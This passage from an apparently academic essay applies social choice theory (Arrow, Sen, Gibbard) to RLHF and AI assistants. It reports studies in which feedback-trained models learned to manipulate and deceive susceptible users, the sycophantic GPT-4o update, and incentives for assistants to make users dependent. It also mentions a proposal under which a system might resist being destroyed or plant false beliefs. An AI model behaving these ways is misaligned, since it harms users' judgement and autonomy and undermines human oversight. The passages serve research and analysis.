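If we do allow comparisons between people, we can ask how much an aggregation method loses by ignoring strength of preference. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) scale everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 3 means that the method may deliver only a third of what was possible. Their bounds depend on how consistently people choose, which they measure with a number I'll write as η to distinguish it from the β above. At η = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 picks it only 62% of the time.

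Their argument that some loss is unavoidable uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose η = 5 and there are many possible answers. Twenty per cent of the residents value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The strong preferences of the few and the weak preferences of the many then cancel out, and every answer wins about 50% of its comparisons against every other. The data look as if nobody cared. On average, though, the special answer is worth 0.20 to a resident and each of the others 0.08. No method can tell which answer is special if all it has is one anonymous comparison per person. In general, the distortion of any such method is at least

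(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are enough answers, which is about 2.5 at η = 5 and close to η/2 for larger values.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for leaving the base model, its distortion is at least about η for large η and grows at most in proportion to η². If the policy has to stay close to the base model, the distortion can grow exponentially with η. This happens if most comparisons are against a popular answer that the base model almost never gives. The answers the model does give are then scored by how they compare with the popular one, and an answer that is better on average may well score lower than a worse one.

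The exponential growth requires a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the base model gives. According to Oko, Ulichney and colleagues in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion when there is no mismatch. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) When there is a mismatch, the distortion grows in proportion to η times a measure of the mismatch. So a town that had residents compare its own assistant's answers would lose little more than is unavoidable when it asks only for comparisons. It would have more reason to worry if it bought comparisons of another model's answers.

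### What a reward function can take into account

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any score, independently of the others. An actual reward function computes scores from features of the text, so adjusting it to raise one answer's score also changes the scores of many others. As a result, it can violate even the Pareto principle, by failing to score one answer above another when everyone prefers the first.

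Suppose a reward function is a weighted sum of two features, length and clarity. Every resident likes clarity, while 60% like length and 40% dislike it, and all of them care more about a whole extra paragraph than about any difference in clarity. They compare four answers to the same question: a basic answer, the basic answer with one word made clearer, a version with one extra paragraph, and a version with ten extra paragraphs that is also a good deal clearer. Each of the longer versions beats the basic answer by 60 to 40. But if one extra paragraph raises the score modestly, ten raise it ten times as much, which is far too much for an answer that only 60% prefer. A negative weight on clarity lowers that answer's score. If an extra paragraph counts as 1, the clearer word as 0.01 and the greater clarity of the longest version as 1, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all six pairs gives a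 weight of about 0.22 to each paragraph and about −1.75 to clarity. The basic answer then scores slightly higher than the version with the clearer word, although every resident prefers the clearer version.

The two features could express the residents' agreement with any positive weight on clarity, but a negative weight gave a lower loss. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen with a wide family of loss functions when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Developers often train the features along with the weights, so this case doesn't fully describe their practice. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer kinds of reward function. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that reweighting the loss can restore the Pareto principle, which suggests that the failure comes from how the reward is fitted, not from a limit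 on what scores can express.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features can expose disagreements that no reward function can fit. The three residents rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. If the features can't distinguish A from C, both get the same score, and the reward function implies a 50% win rate between them instead of two-thirds for C. If the features distinguish all three answers, the reward function has to fit the whole cycle. A win rate of two-thirds requires a lead of log 2, or about 0.69, so the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A would have to add up to 2.08. But score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. Dong and colleagues prove that the total error of a reward function splits exactly into a part due to distinctions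 that the features miss and a part due to disagreements that no set of scores can fit.

In experiments with sentence encoders and three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Richer features alone can't explain why error rose beyond that point, because a reward function can always ignore a distinction that its features make. In the example with three residents, the best fit gives all three answers the same score whether or not the features separate A from C, so the error is the same size and only its source changes. The rise must come from limits on the reward functions or from how they were trained. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a larger model will make the disagreement go away.

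### A resident chosen at random

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine how pooled training affects each person. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights that differ between people. They summarise a trained model by its impact, a list of how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average, compared with choosing between the two answers by coin toss. We can calculate how well the model serves a particular person by multiplying each entry by that person's weight for the feature and adding up the results.

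They prove that if the questions in training resemble those in use, a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons has exactly the same impact as a much simpler procedure, which picks a rater at random for each question and does what that rater would choose. This makes RLHF look better in some respects than one might expect. If the raters' choices contain no random errors, nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. And if everyone has identical preferences, the model follows them. They call this unanimity, but it is a weaker condition than the one in Ge and colleagues' result, which covers people who agree about one pair of answers and disagree about others.

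Picking a resident at random gives no extra weight to people with unusually strong preferences. In the bus timetable case, 90% of the draws would favour the picture, and the expected total would be 0.9 × −110 = −99. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that there is no limit to how much worse such a procedure can do than the best policy. The equivalence also holds only for a model that chooses answers with the fitted probabilities. A model pushed harder towards high rewards, as with β = 10 above, picks the majority's answer more often than a random draw would.

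Real preferences seem less extreme than this worst case. In four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, following a randomly chosen person's preferences lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. Even so, among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, both the pooled model and the policy with the highest total welfare left some worse off than a coin toss would have. Other policies maximised welfare while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. Average welfare declined as the floor rose, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences reduced welfare for others. But a developer can set such a floor only after estimating each person's preferences separately.

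### Repairs

Some repairs involve collecting more information from each person. In the example of the minority with strong preferences, one comparison per resident shows only even odds. If each resident makes two, a pattern may appear, because people who pick the special answer once will tend to pick it again. Chidambaram and colleagues, and later Ge and colleagues, studied models in which utility depends on a fixed set of features. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary of their results, one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but two are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how preferences vary across the population. A developer could then maximise total welfare or a more egalitarian measure. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues get a similar result by asking people to pick the best of three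 answers instead of the better of two. The time people take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

These repairs cost little compared with training a model, though developers must keep track of which comparisons came from the same person. But Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound still applies to any method that avoids answers which lose to every rival by majority vote. To do right by a small group with strong preferences, a method must sometimes choose such an answer, which many people would regard as a fault in a voting rule.

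Other repairs keep the simple comparisons but do not turn them into scores. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers, chosen so that when raters compare an answer drawn from it with one drawn from any other distribution, they are on average at least as likely to prefer the first. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to policies, looking for the one that does best against the rival that would beat it most often, usually by training the model against earlier versions of itself. For the three residents whose preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one-third. When one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so in the example with the misspelt answer it picks A, whereas RLHF picks B.

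We can't tell from the comparisons which of them is right. Suppose the 60% who like short answers value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Then B is worth 0.94 on average and A only 0.6. But the comparisons would be the same if the 60% valued B at 0.1 and the 40% valued it at 0.2, and then B would be worth only 0.14 on average and A still 0.6. Nash learning has the better guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds their lower bound, with or without a requirement to stay near the base model, so no method that uses only one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee less distortion. But Nash learning doesn't account for how strongly people prefer an answer, so it would still show everyone a picture of the bus timetable.

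### Tastes in ice cream

None of these results depends on what people are comparing. Suppose the town is choosing one flavour of ice cream, and 60% of residents rank vanilla first, pistachio second and slightly melted pistachio third, while the other 40% rank pistachio first, slightly melted pistachio second and vanilla third. The fitted reward puts pistachio first. If 90 people slightly prefer pistachio and 10 are allergic to nuts, the comparisons will not show how much the 10 would suffer. Arrow's theorem also applies to flavours as much as to laws. Nobody would conclude from this that a taste for vanilla belongs to the community rather than its members, or that it resists aggregation in some deep way.

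These are failures to combine individual preferences properly, so they cannot by themselves show that public values are special. They give the town good reasons to be careful with RLHF, but a defender of aggregation can accept them all and ask for better questions and a better rule. If the town knew exactly how much every resident would enjoy every flavour, and how to weigh one person's enjoyment against another's, it would know enough to choose the ice cream. A critic who thinks that privacy or equity is different has to say what would still be missing if the town knew just as much about how each resident felt about the assistant's answers. Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem comes closer to an answer than Arrow's does, because it is about who gets to decide. It shows that the Pareto principle conflicts with even a minimal right to decide one's own affairs.

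## Autonomy: the right to decide, and preferences that the system shapes

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argues that society should leave some decisions to the person they concern, even if most of that person's neighbours have a view. His examples are the colour of a person's walls and whether someone sleeps on their back or their belly.

### Prude, Lewd and one book

Sen proves that no aggregation rule can meet three conditions at once. The first two, which Arrow also uses, are that the rule accepts any combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain) and satisfies the Pareto principle. The third, minimal liberalism, is that for each of at least two people, there is at least one pair of options that the collective ranking orders according to that person's preference, whatever anyone else prefers.

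Sen requires only that any finite set of options contain one that is at least as good as all the others, which is a weaker demand on the collective ranking than Arrow's. Arrow's own conditions become compatible under this weaker requirement, as Geist (2009) points out in a lecture also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, but Sen's remain incompatible.

The proof needs two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because the thought amuses him. His next choice is to read it himself, and he would hate to see it go unread. Their rankings are:

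- Prude: no one reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads
- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, no one reads

Prude and Lewd both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so "Prude reads" ranks higher under the Pareto principle. Lewd has the right to decide between reading the book himself and no one reading it, and he wants to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "no one reads". Prude has the same right over his own reading and prefers not to read it, so "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads". These rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome the rule chooses, it ranks another one higher.

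The problem does not depend on the book example. Suppose one person has a right over options A and B, and another over C and D. The first ranks the options D, A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, D, A. The first person's right puts A above B, both prefer B to C, the second person's right puts C above D, and both prefer D to A. These rankings form a cycle, so every option is ranked below another. The same happens in a larger society if everyone else shares the two preferences on which these people agree. Geist also proves a version in which each right works in only one direction, so that a person can insist on A over B but not on B over A.

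The cycle comes from preferences about other people's private affairs. If Prude cared more about his own reading than about Lewd's, he would not prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and no unanimous preference would complete the cycle.

Better data on wellbeing would not help. Suppose we know that each man gets 10 units of wellbeing from his favourite outcome, 6 from the next and 0 from the last, and that the units are comparable. "Prude reads" then gives a total of 16, "no one reads" gives 10 and "Lewd reads" gives 6. Any formula that goes up when everybody is better off will rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", whether it adds up wellbeing or gives priority to the worse off. The numbers measure each man's wellbeing under each outcome, but they don't include Lewd's right to decide what he reads.

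RLHF in its simplest form, with a separate score for each option, has the same limitation. It reproduces the Borda count, which accepts any rankings and respects the Pareto principle, so by Sen's theorem it cannot guarantee each of two people the right to make even one decision. In this case it gives "Prude reads" 3 points, "no one reads" 2 and "Lewd reads" 1, so the lowest reward goes to the outcome that would result if each man decided for himself whether to read the book.

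### Rating answers to someone else's question

When raters compare answers to a personal question that someone else asked, all their preferences are about another person's affairs. Suppose the woman of eighty asks the town's assistant about living alone, and a man asks how much wine he can safely drink. The assistant can lay out the facts and leave the decision to them, or it can push them towards the care home and the mineral water. Each would like to be left to decide, but each cares even more that the assistant should push the other. Her ranking is therefore:

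only he is pushed, both are pushed, neither is pushed, only she is pushed

and his is the mirror image. Both prefer "both are pushed" to "neither is pushed". His right over his own answer puts "neither" above "only he is pushed", and her right over hers puts "only he is pushed" above "both". This is Sen's cycle again. If the town asks each of them to rate the answers to the other's question, the assistant will learn to push them both. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, mentions the resemblance to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do the best thing for themselves end up with a result that both like less than another.

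Not all real raters are busybodies, and a defender of RLHF can say that many would mark down an answer that lectures an old woman about her own life. Sen found a similar solution in 1976. In Suzumura's reconstruction, a person is liberal if he wants his preferences to count only where they are compatible with what others want within their own protected spheres. A liberal still insists on his own rights. If the rights are consistent and at least one person is liberal, some rule respects both the rights and a Pareto principle restricted to the preferences people want counted.

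One liberal is enough because the Pareto principle requires unanimity, so his refusal to count a nosey preference works as a veto. It would not be a veto in RLHF, because if one rater in a thousand refuses to judge other people's private decisions, the win rate moves by a tenth of a percentage point.

The town could instead throw out the nosey ratings, much as Ronald Dworkin proposed to disregard what he called external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should do or have. But it would first have to recognise them. Geist observes that Prude may not be nosey if he is worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. Similarly, a rater may favour the care home because they want to run other people's lives or because their aunt once lay on the kitchen floor for two days, and the rating would look the same in either case.

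A stronger objection is that there is no right to protect once other people mind. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued in 1971 that liberalism includes no general presumption in favour of individual choice when one person's choices affect the welfare of others. In his reply, Sen (1971) accepted that this kind of liberalism never conflicts with the Pareto principle, but he called it an "empty box" because it adds nothing to that principle and would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. His answer seems right for the cases that matter here, since only unpopular choices need a rule to protect them.

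### Giving up a right

In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), the philosopher Allan Gibbard tried to save both the rights and the Pareto principle by arguing that people may use their rights or bargain them away. *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (Mapping Ignorance, 2020) retells his example. Alice would rather marry Bob than Charlie, but would rather marry Charlie than stay single. Bob would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie, who is happy with any outcome. If Bob uses his right to stay single, Alice will use her right to marry Charlie, which is the outcome Bob likes least. Bob does better to give up his right and marry Alice.

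Gibbard turned this into a general rule. A person waives his right to have x instead of y if using it would let others, through their own rights and unanimous preferences, bring about something he likes no better than y. Prude therefore waives his right to leave the book unread, because Lewd would then read it. The outcome is "Prude reads", which both men prefer to Lewd reading it. Gibbard proved that a rule of this kind always exists.

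Jerry Kelly proposed changing Gibbard's rule so that people would waive a right only if using it would leave them strictly worse off, not merely no better off. Suzumura proved that this small change makes the rule impossible again, even without the Pareto principle. He didn't conclude that Gibbard was wrong, since using a right takes effort and information and may not be worth it to someone who gains nothing. But it is odd for the consistency of a theory of rights to depend on how people treat outcomes they consider equally good.

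Sen's main complaint was that Gibbard resolves every conflict by setting aside the right, never the Pareto principle. A Gibbardian can reply that the holder of the right chose to waive it, and that it would be patronising to stop him. This reply is convincing when Prude and Lewd actually make a deal, but less so when a planner infers from their preferences that they would have made one. Sen also doubted that they would make the deal, since Lewd can hardly check that Prude is reading the book, and either of them may think that people should mind their own business.

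Gibbard's argument supports a constraint on the town's assistant that the user can waive. If the eighty-year-old woman tells the assistant that she is tired of weighing options and wants a recommendation, it should give her one. The raters can't waive the constraint for her, because she has made no bargain with them. Predicting that she would have agreed doesn't entitle the developers to waive it either, at least if Gibbard's appeal to free contract is to hold.

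### Rights as limits on the options

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to Sen's treatment of rights, arguing that a right doesn't rank one social outcome above another. People exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society may then use a collective ranking to choose among the remaining possibilities. In Sen's example, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, which leaves society with no further choice to make. Nozick accepts that both men would have preferred a different outcome, and that they may still make a deal if they can.

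A developer can copy this structure by removing the answers that make a decision for the user, then training the assistant to give the highest-scoring answer among the rest. A penalty in the reward function works differently, because its effect depends on how strongly raters prefer the penalized answers. Suppose the base model pushes the woman half the time, and raters' preferences give the pushy answer a reward 1 higher than the respectful one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the pushy answer by e, so the assistant gives it 73% of the time. A penalty of 10 reduces this to about 1 time in 8,000. If a new group of raters likes pushy answers more, raising the reward difference before the penalty from 1 to 5, the assistant gives them about 1 time in 150 despite the same penalty. If the developers had removed the pushy answers from the options, the change of raters would have made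 no difference.

For any cap above zero on the rate of pushy answers, some penalty in the single score produces the same policy. But the size of that penalty depends on everything else in the reward, so the developers have to find it again whenever the ratings change. A cap is also hard to apply, because somebody has to recognise a pushy answer. If a classifier gives every answer at least a 1% chance of being pushy, a rule that tolerates no risk excludes every answer. In practice the town has to accept some rate of error, but it can set that rate separately from the reward, so that the limit stays the same however popular pushy answers are. The town also has to decide which decisions belong to whom. It can't work this out from the ratings, because they include everyone's opinion about every decision.

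Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, is one of several critics who think Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty. They think liberty consists in what a person may choose to do, not in whether the outcome matches that person's preferences. Theorists represent this as a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences.

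Geist gives an example from Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura that shows the difference. Two neighbours each decide whether to wear white or blue. One likes to match and the other likes to differ. Their rankings, with the matcher's shirt first, are:

- Matcher: white–white, blue–blue, blue–white, white–blue
- Differer: blue–white, white–blue, white–white, blue–blue

Neither knows what the other will wear, so each avoids the colour that could lead to his worst outcome. The matcher puts on blue and the differer puts on white. But the matcher would have preferred both of them to wear white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in his own shirt. If he has a right over that pair of outcomes in Sen's sense, the actual outcome violates it, even though he chose his own shirt. It seems more natural to say that he was free to choose and had bad luck.

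The game form removes the contradiction because rights no longer determine how outcomes are ranked. Prude and Lewd, each acting freely, still end up with a result that both like less than another, which is what disturbed Sen. But the game form is more practical than Sen's version as a guide for building an assistant, because an auditor doesn't need to know what the woman wants. The auditor can read the transcript and check whether the assistant described home care as well as the care home, and whether it sent off an application without asking.

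The philosopher Jonathan Riley offers an answer in the spirit of John Stuart Mill. He applies the Pareto principle to the choice of a code of rights, and then to what individuals choose when they comply with the code, but not directly to who reads which book. He also distinguishes having a right from how a person uses it. On this view, the residents' preferences could decide what constraints the assistant works under, and the raters' opinions of a particular woman's housing could not override those constraints. This division is attractive, but it needs some limit on the codes that people may propose. Otherwise, Prude and Lewd might both favour a code under which prudes read novels and lewd people do not, and the original problem would return in the choice of code.

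Some political philosophers think of freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has even an unused power to interfere with a person at will. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004), Christian List argues that this idea, which Philip Pettit developed as republican freedom, is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and so runs into a version of the same paradox. He adds that republicans can't easily escape the paradox by restricting which preferences people may have. Even with such a restriction, a person who is left alone only because her neighbours happen not to be nosey still depends on their goodwill. A republican would therefore be unhappy with an assistant that respects the woman's choice because this year's raters were tolerant, and would want a constraint that next year's raters cannot train away.

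People may disagree only because they see the options differently. A rater may describe the care home as safety, while the woman describes it as giving up her garden. Hun Chung's *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (2019) generalised Sen's theorem to people who conceive of the same events differently. According to Mapping Ignorance, Chung proved that the conflict can still arise, though some had hoped that this diversity would soften the paradox. Even if a system lets each person see the options in their own way, someone therefore still has to decide whose choice it is, and any constraint has to be written in somebody's terms.

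None of these replies shows that a preference-based rule can respect both the Pareto principle and rights that stay fixed whatever people want. Each gives something up, and most take the rights out of the ranking and make them limits on what the ranking is used to decide, which a developer can also do. But all the replies aim to protect the right-holder's own choice, and this is less straightforward when the assistant has helped form that choice.

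### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called this adaptive preference formation and used it to argue against utilitarianism. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if people stop wanting what they cannot have. Suppose the town closes its home-care service, and after a year the woman of eighty no longer wants to live at home. A survey would correctly record that she is content. Her new preference is sincere, but it is poor evidence that closing the service was acceptable, because the closure produced it.

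Elster thought only some changes of preference were suspect. A person may learn from trying something, or may deliberately train herself to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Adaptive preferences, by contrast, form without the person's awareness. They also tend to reverse when the options return, whereas someone who has learned what each life is like will not keep changing her preference with her circumstances. If the town reopened the service and the woman immediately wanted to go home, that would suggest her earlier preference was adaptive.

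Defenders of preference-based welfare can reply with the economist John Harsanyi's distinction between a person's manifest preferences, which appear in her behaviour, and her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. He held that social welfare should count only true preferences. This deals with the case of a woman who has never heard of home care. It is less clear how it applies to a woman whose tastes have changed, because she may know all the facts and have both an old and a new set of preferences, neither of them mistaken. There is also a danger that an official could dismiss any contented resident's preference as adaptive and make her decisions for her.

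### When the assistant changes what people want

An AI assistant may both form a person's preference and try to satisfy it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem formally. The usual model of reinforcement learning keeps a person's reward function fixed while the system acts. The paper's model lets it change over time and depend on what the system does. If θₜ stands for what the person wants at time t, the reward for an action a in situation s is R(s, a; θₜ), and the action affects θₜ₊₁ as well as the next situation.

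In a simple example, the assistant can either lay out the woman's options or tell her what to do in each of ten weeks. At first she values a week of being given options at 5 and a week of being told what to do at 1. After one week of being told, she gets used to it and values each further week of it at 8. The total value of the ten weeks therefore depends on whether we use her original preferences or her later ones.

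| Judged by | Lay out options every week | Tell her what to do every week |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants at the start | 50 | 10 |
| What she wants at each moment | 50 | 73 |
| What she wants at the end | 50 | 80 |

Suppose an assistant is trained to maximise the satisfaction a user reports each week, and telling her what to do leads to one bad week followed by nine good ones. The assistant will tell her what to do, even though her ratings are all honest and nobody has told it to make her dependent. The incentive arises because training rewards a change in what she wants as if it were better service.

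If the assistant looked only one week ahead, it would lay out the options, since 5 is more than 1. Carroll and colleagues find that how far ahead a system optimises can partly control this kind of influence, but a short horizon doesn't help if the influence is rewarded at once. A system that always goes by what people wanted at the start has the opposite fault, because it would never encourage a man to try the physiotherapy that he dreads now but would be grateful for in a month.

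The most cautious proposal permits a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by the standard of every set of preferences the person might have. If we count laying out options as inaction, this rules out telling the woman what to do, because she would be worse off by the standard of her original preferences. It also rules out the physiotherapy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and conclude that each either allows undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. This doesn't prove that no better definition exists, but it makes it hard to believe that we can simply ask people what they prefer without specifying when.

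Some of the same researchers later trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that the models learned manipulative tactics that earned them better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. This would hardly show in an average over all users. The simulated users were also language models, so the experiment shows what the training can reward, not how often real people would be manipulated.

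### Evidence from flattering assistants

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they said. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with the product change over time. A longer account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

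OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy, so it relied on the evaluations and the trial and released the model. This is fairly strong evidence that people's ratings of single answers can favour an assistant that the same public rejects when it sees the pattern. It is weaker evidence against human feedback in general, because by OpenAI's account the older reward signal did better than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the complaints that led to the withdrawal were also expressions of preference.

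Controlled experiments have measured both how flattery from AI affects people and how they rate it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, including in cases that involved deception or manipulation. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering assistant. Those who talked to the flattering one became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

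*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in politics, from three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they considered the disagreeable one highly biased. If they had been raters, they would have given the most reward to the assistant that made their existing views more extreme.

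These effects can occur even when nobody has told the chatbot to flatter. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about groups of three numbers with the help of an AI system. An unmodified model made people less likely to find the rule and raised their confidence about as much as one instructed to be agreeable. Participants who instead saw examples drawn without regard to their current guess found the rule five times as often. Because the task has a right answer, the harm is easy to measure, but the results are better evidence about beliefs than about what people want from life.

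*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real-world conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that they might distort users' picture of reality or lead users to hand over their value judgements or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for such disempowerment. This is a correlation, and people who want someone else to decide may be pleased when an assistant does. On Gibbard's view, these users could be legitimately waiving their right to decide, but the ratings don't show whether they are doing so or following a habit that the assistant created.

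The experiments were all short. They show that flattery can shift beliefs and intentions within one session and that people like it, but they don't show that it changes what anyone wants a year later, the change that matters most in the example of the woman and her ten weeks. A developer can also respond within the preference-based approach, for instance by asking people a month later whether they are glad of the advice they got. This would probably detect some of the flattery, but it would not detect the most effective influence, because a person whose preferences have changed completely will be glad of the change.

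### Rewarding what people are able to do

Some researchers would measure what people are able to do rather than ask what they want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system that tries to increase human power, meaning people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The system does not estimate which of these goals a person actually has. It does need a model of the world and of how people would behave if they had a given goal, including their mistakes and the social norms they follow. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from a list of axioms.

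The calculation starts with one person and one goal. C is roughly the probability that she would reach the goal if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is then

I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ), with ζ > 1

If she can choose with certainty between two outcomes, each has C = 1 and her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes, each has C = ½. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0 bits. The exponent ζ expresses a preference for options she can rely on.

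An assistant scores no higher on this measure for changing what the woman wants. If it persuades her to enjoy being told what to do, the number of goals she could reach stays the same, and that number falls if she forgets how to arrange things for herself. Heitzig and Potham also derive some sensible behaviour in toy models. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and lose 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay, a system that considers only their present power asks for confirmation once and then obeys. It also limits the size of a menu, because people who face too many options choose badly.

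To combine people's power, the 2026 paper uses

P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × I)), with ξ > 0

A person who can choose for certain among k outcomes adds 1/k^ξ to the sum, which the system tries to keep small. With ξ = 1, a person with one option adds 1, one with two adds ½ and one with 32 adds 1/32. Taking away the woman's choice between her home and the care home raises the sum by ½. If one neighbour also has two options, giving him any number of extra options lowers the sum by less than ½, so it can't make up for her loss.

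Two neighbours can, however, because if each goes from two options to five, the gain is 2 × (½ − ⅕) = 0.6. Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's last bit of choice is safe from any gain to n others who start with one bit each if n is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect the woman against 10,000 neighbours, ξ would have to be about 13.3. So the objective can strongly protect somebody's last real choice, which Heitzig and Potham link to the idea of minimal individual rights. But for any fixed ξ, a large enough crowd can still outweigh her, which it couldn't do if her right were a constraint of Nozick's kind. And if ξ is very high, a change that gave thousands of people much wider choices would count for less than one person's step from one option to two. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

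The measure protects how much choice a person has, not particular decisions. If the woman has 32 options and loses half of them, the sum rises by 1/32, a sixteenth of the increase from taking away her only choice. The axioms also require the measure to treat all goals alike, so it makes no difference whether the 16 lost options all involved living at home or were different curtain colours. In Sen's theorem, a right belongs to a person and covers a specific matter. To build such rights into this measure, someone would have to use the list of possible goals, which would mean deciding which distinctions between outcomes are important.

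The formula contains other value choices. Six numbers set how much weight the system gives to reliability, inequality, risk and uneven power over time, and how far it discounts later goals and later power. Somebody must also decide who counts as a person. Heitzig and Potham are unsure how to judge some possible side effects. The system might resist being destroyed, move power from one person to another, or give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate. They present proofs and toy models but no results with real people, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

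Even so, the proposal bears on the claim about form. Its measure of total power depends only on the power of individuals and is a single number that a system can maximise. Such a score can represent much of what people mean by autonomy, if it is built from what people can do and not from what raters prefer. But an assistant that ignores its users' actual wishes might not be very useful. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns what a person wants and gives more weight to the goals she is likely to have. That would make it more helpful, but it could also bring back the incentive to shape her preferences, because the assistant could raise her measured power by teaching her to want whatever is easiest to get.

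## Privacy: choices whose effects fall on other people

The rights in Sen's theorem cover decisions that mainly concern one person, such as the colour of his own walls. Decisions about information are rarely so limited. A man who uploads his contact list to an app hands over the details of everyone in it, and a woman who sends a DNA sample to a testing company also reveals something about her brother. Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) call this interdependent privacy in *IDP-Bench*. In a well-known example, the firm Cambridge Analytica collected data through Facebook from people who had agreed to take a survey and from their friends, who had not given consent.

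The law often treats privacy as something each person holds separately. If the police wrongly search your friend's bag and find evidence against you, American courts treat the violated right as your friend's, so you can't object to the search (Solove, 2011, *Why Privacy Isn't Merely an Individual Right*). The political scientist Priscilla Regan thought this individualistic view had also given lawmakers a poor basis for policy. In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), she argued that privacy matters to society in three ways, which she called its common, public and collective value.

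Privacy has common value because nearly everyone wants some, though in different amounts, and can recognise the same interest in others. Its public value is its worth to democratic politics, which needs secret ballots and places where people can try out unpopular opinions. (Scholars of public administration use "public value" much more broadly.) Regan called privacy a collective value because technology and markets make it hard for any one person to have it unless everyone has roughly the same minimum.

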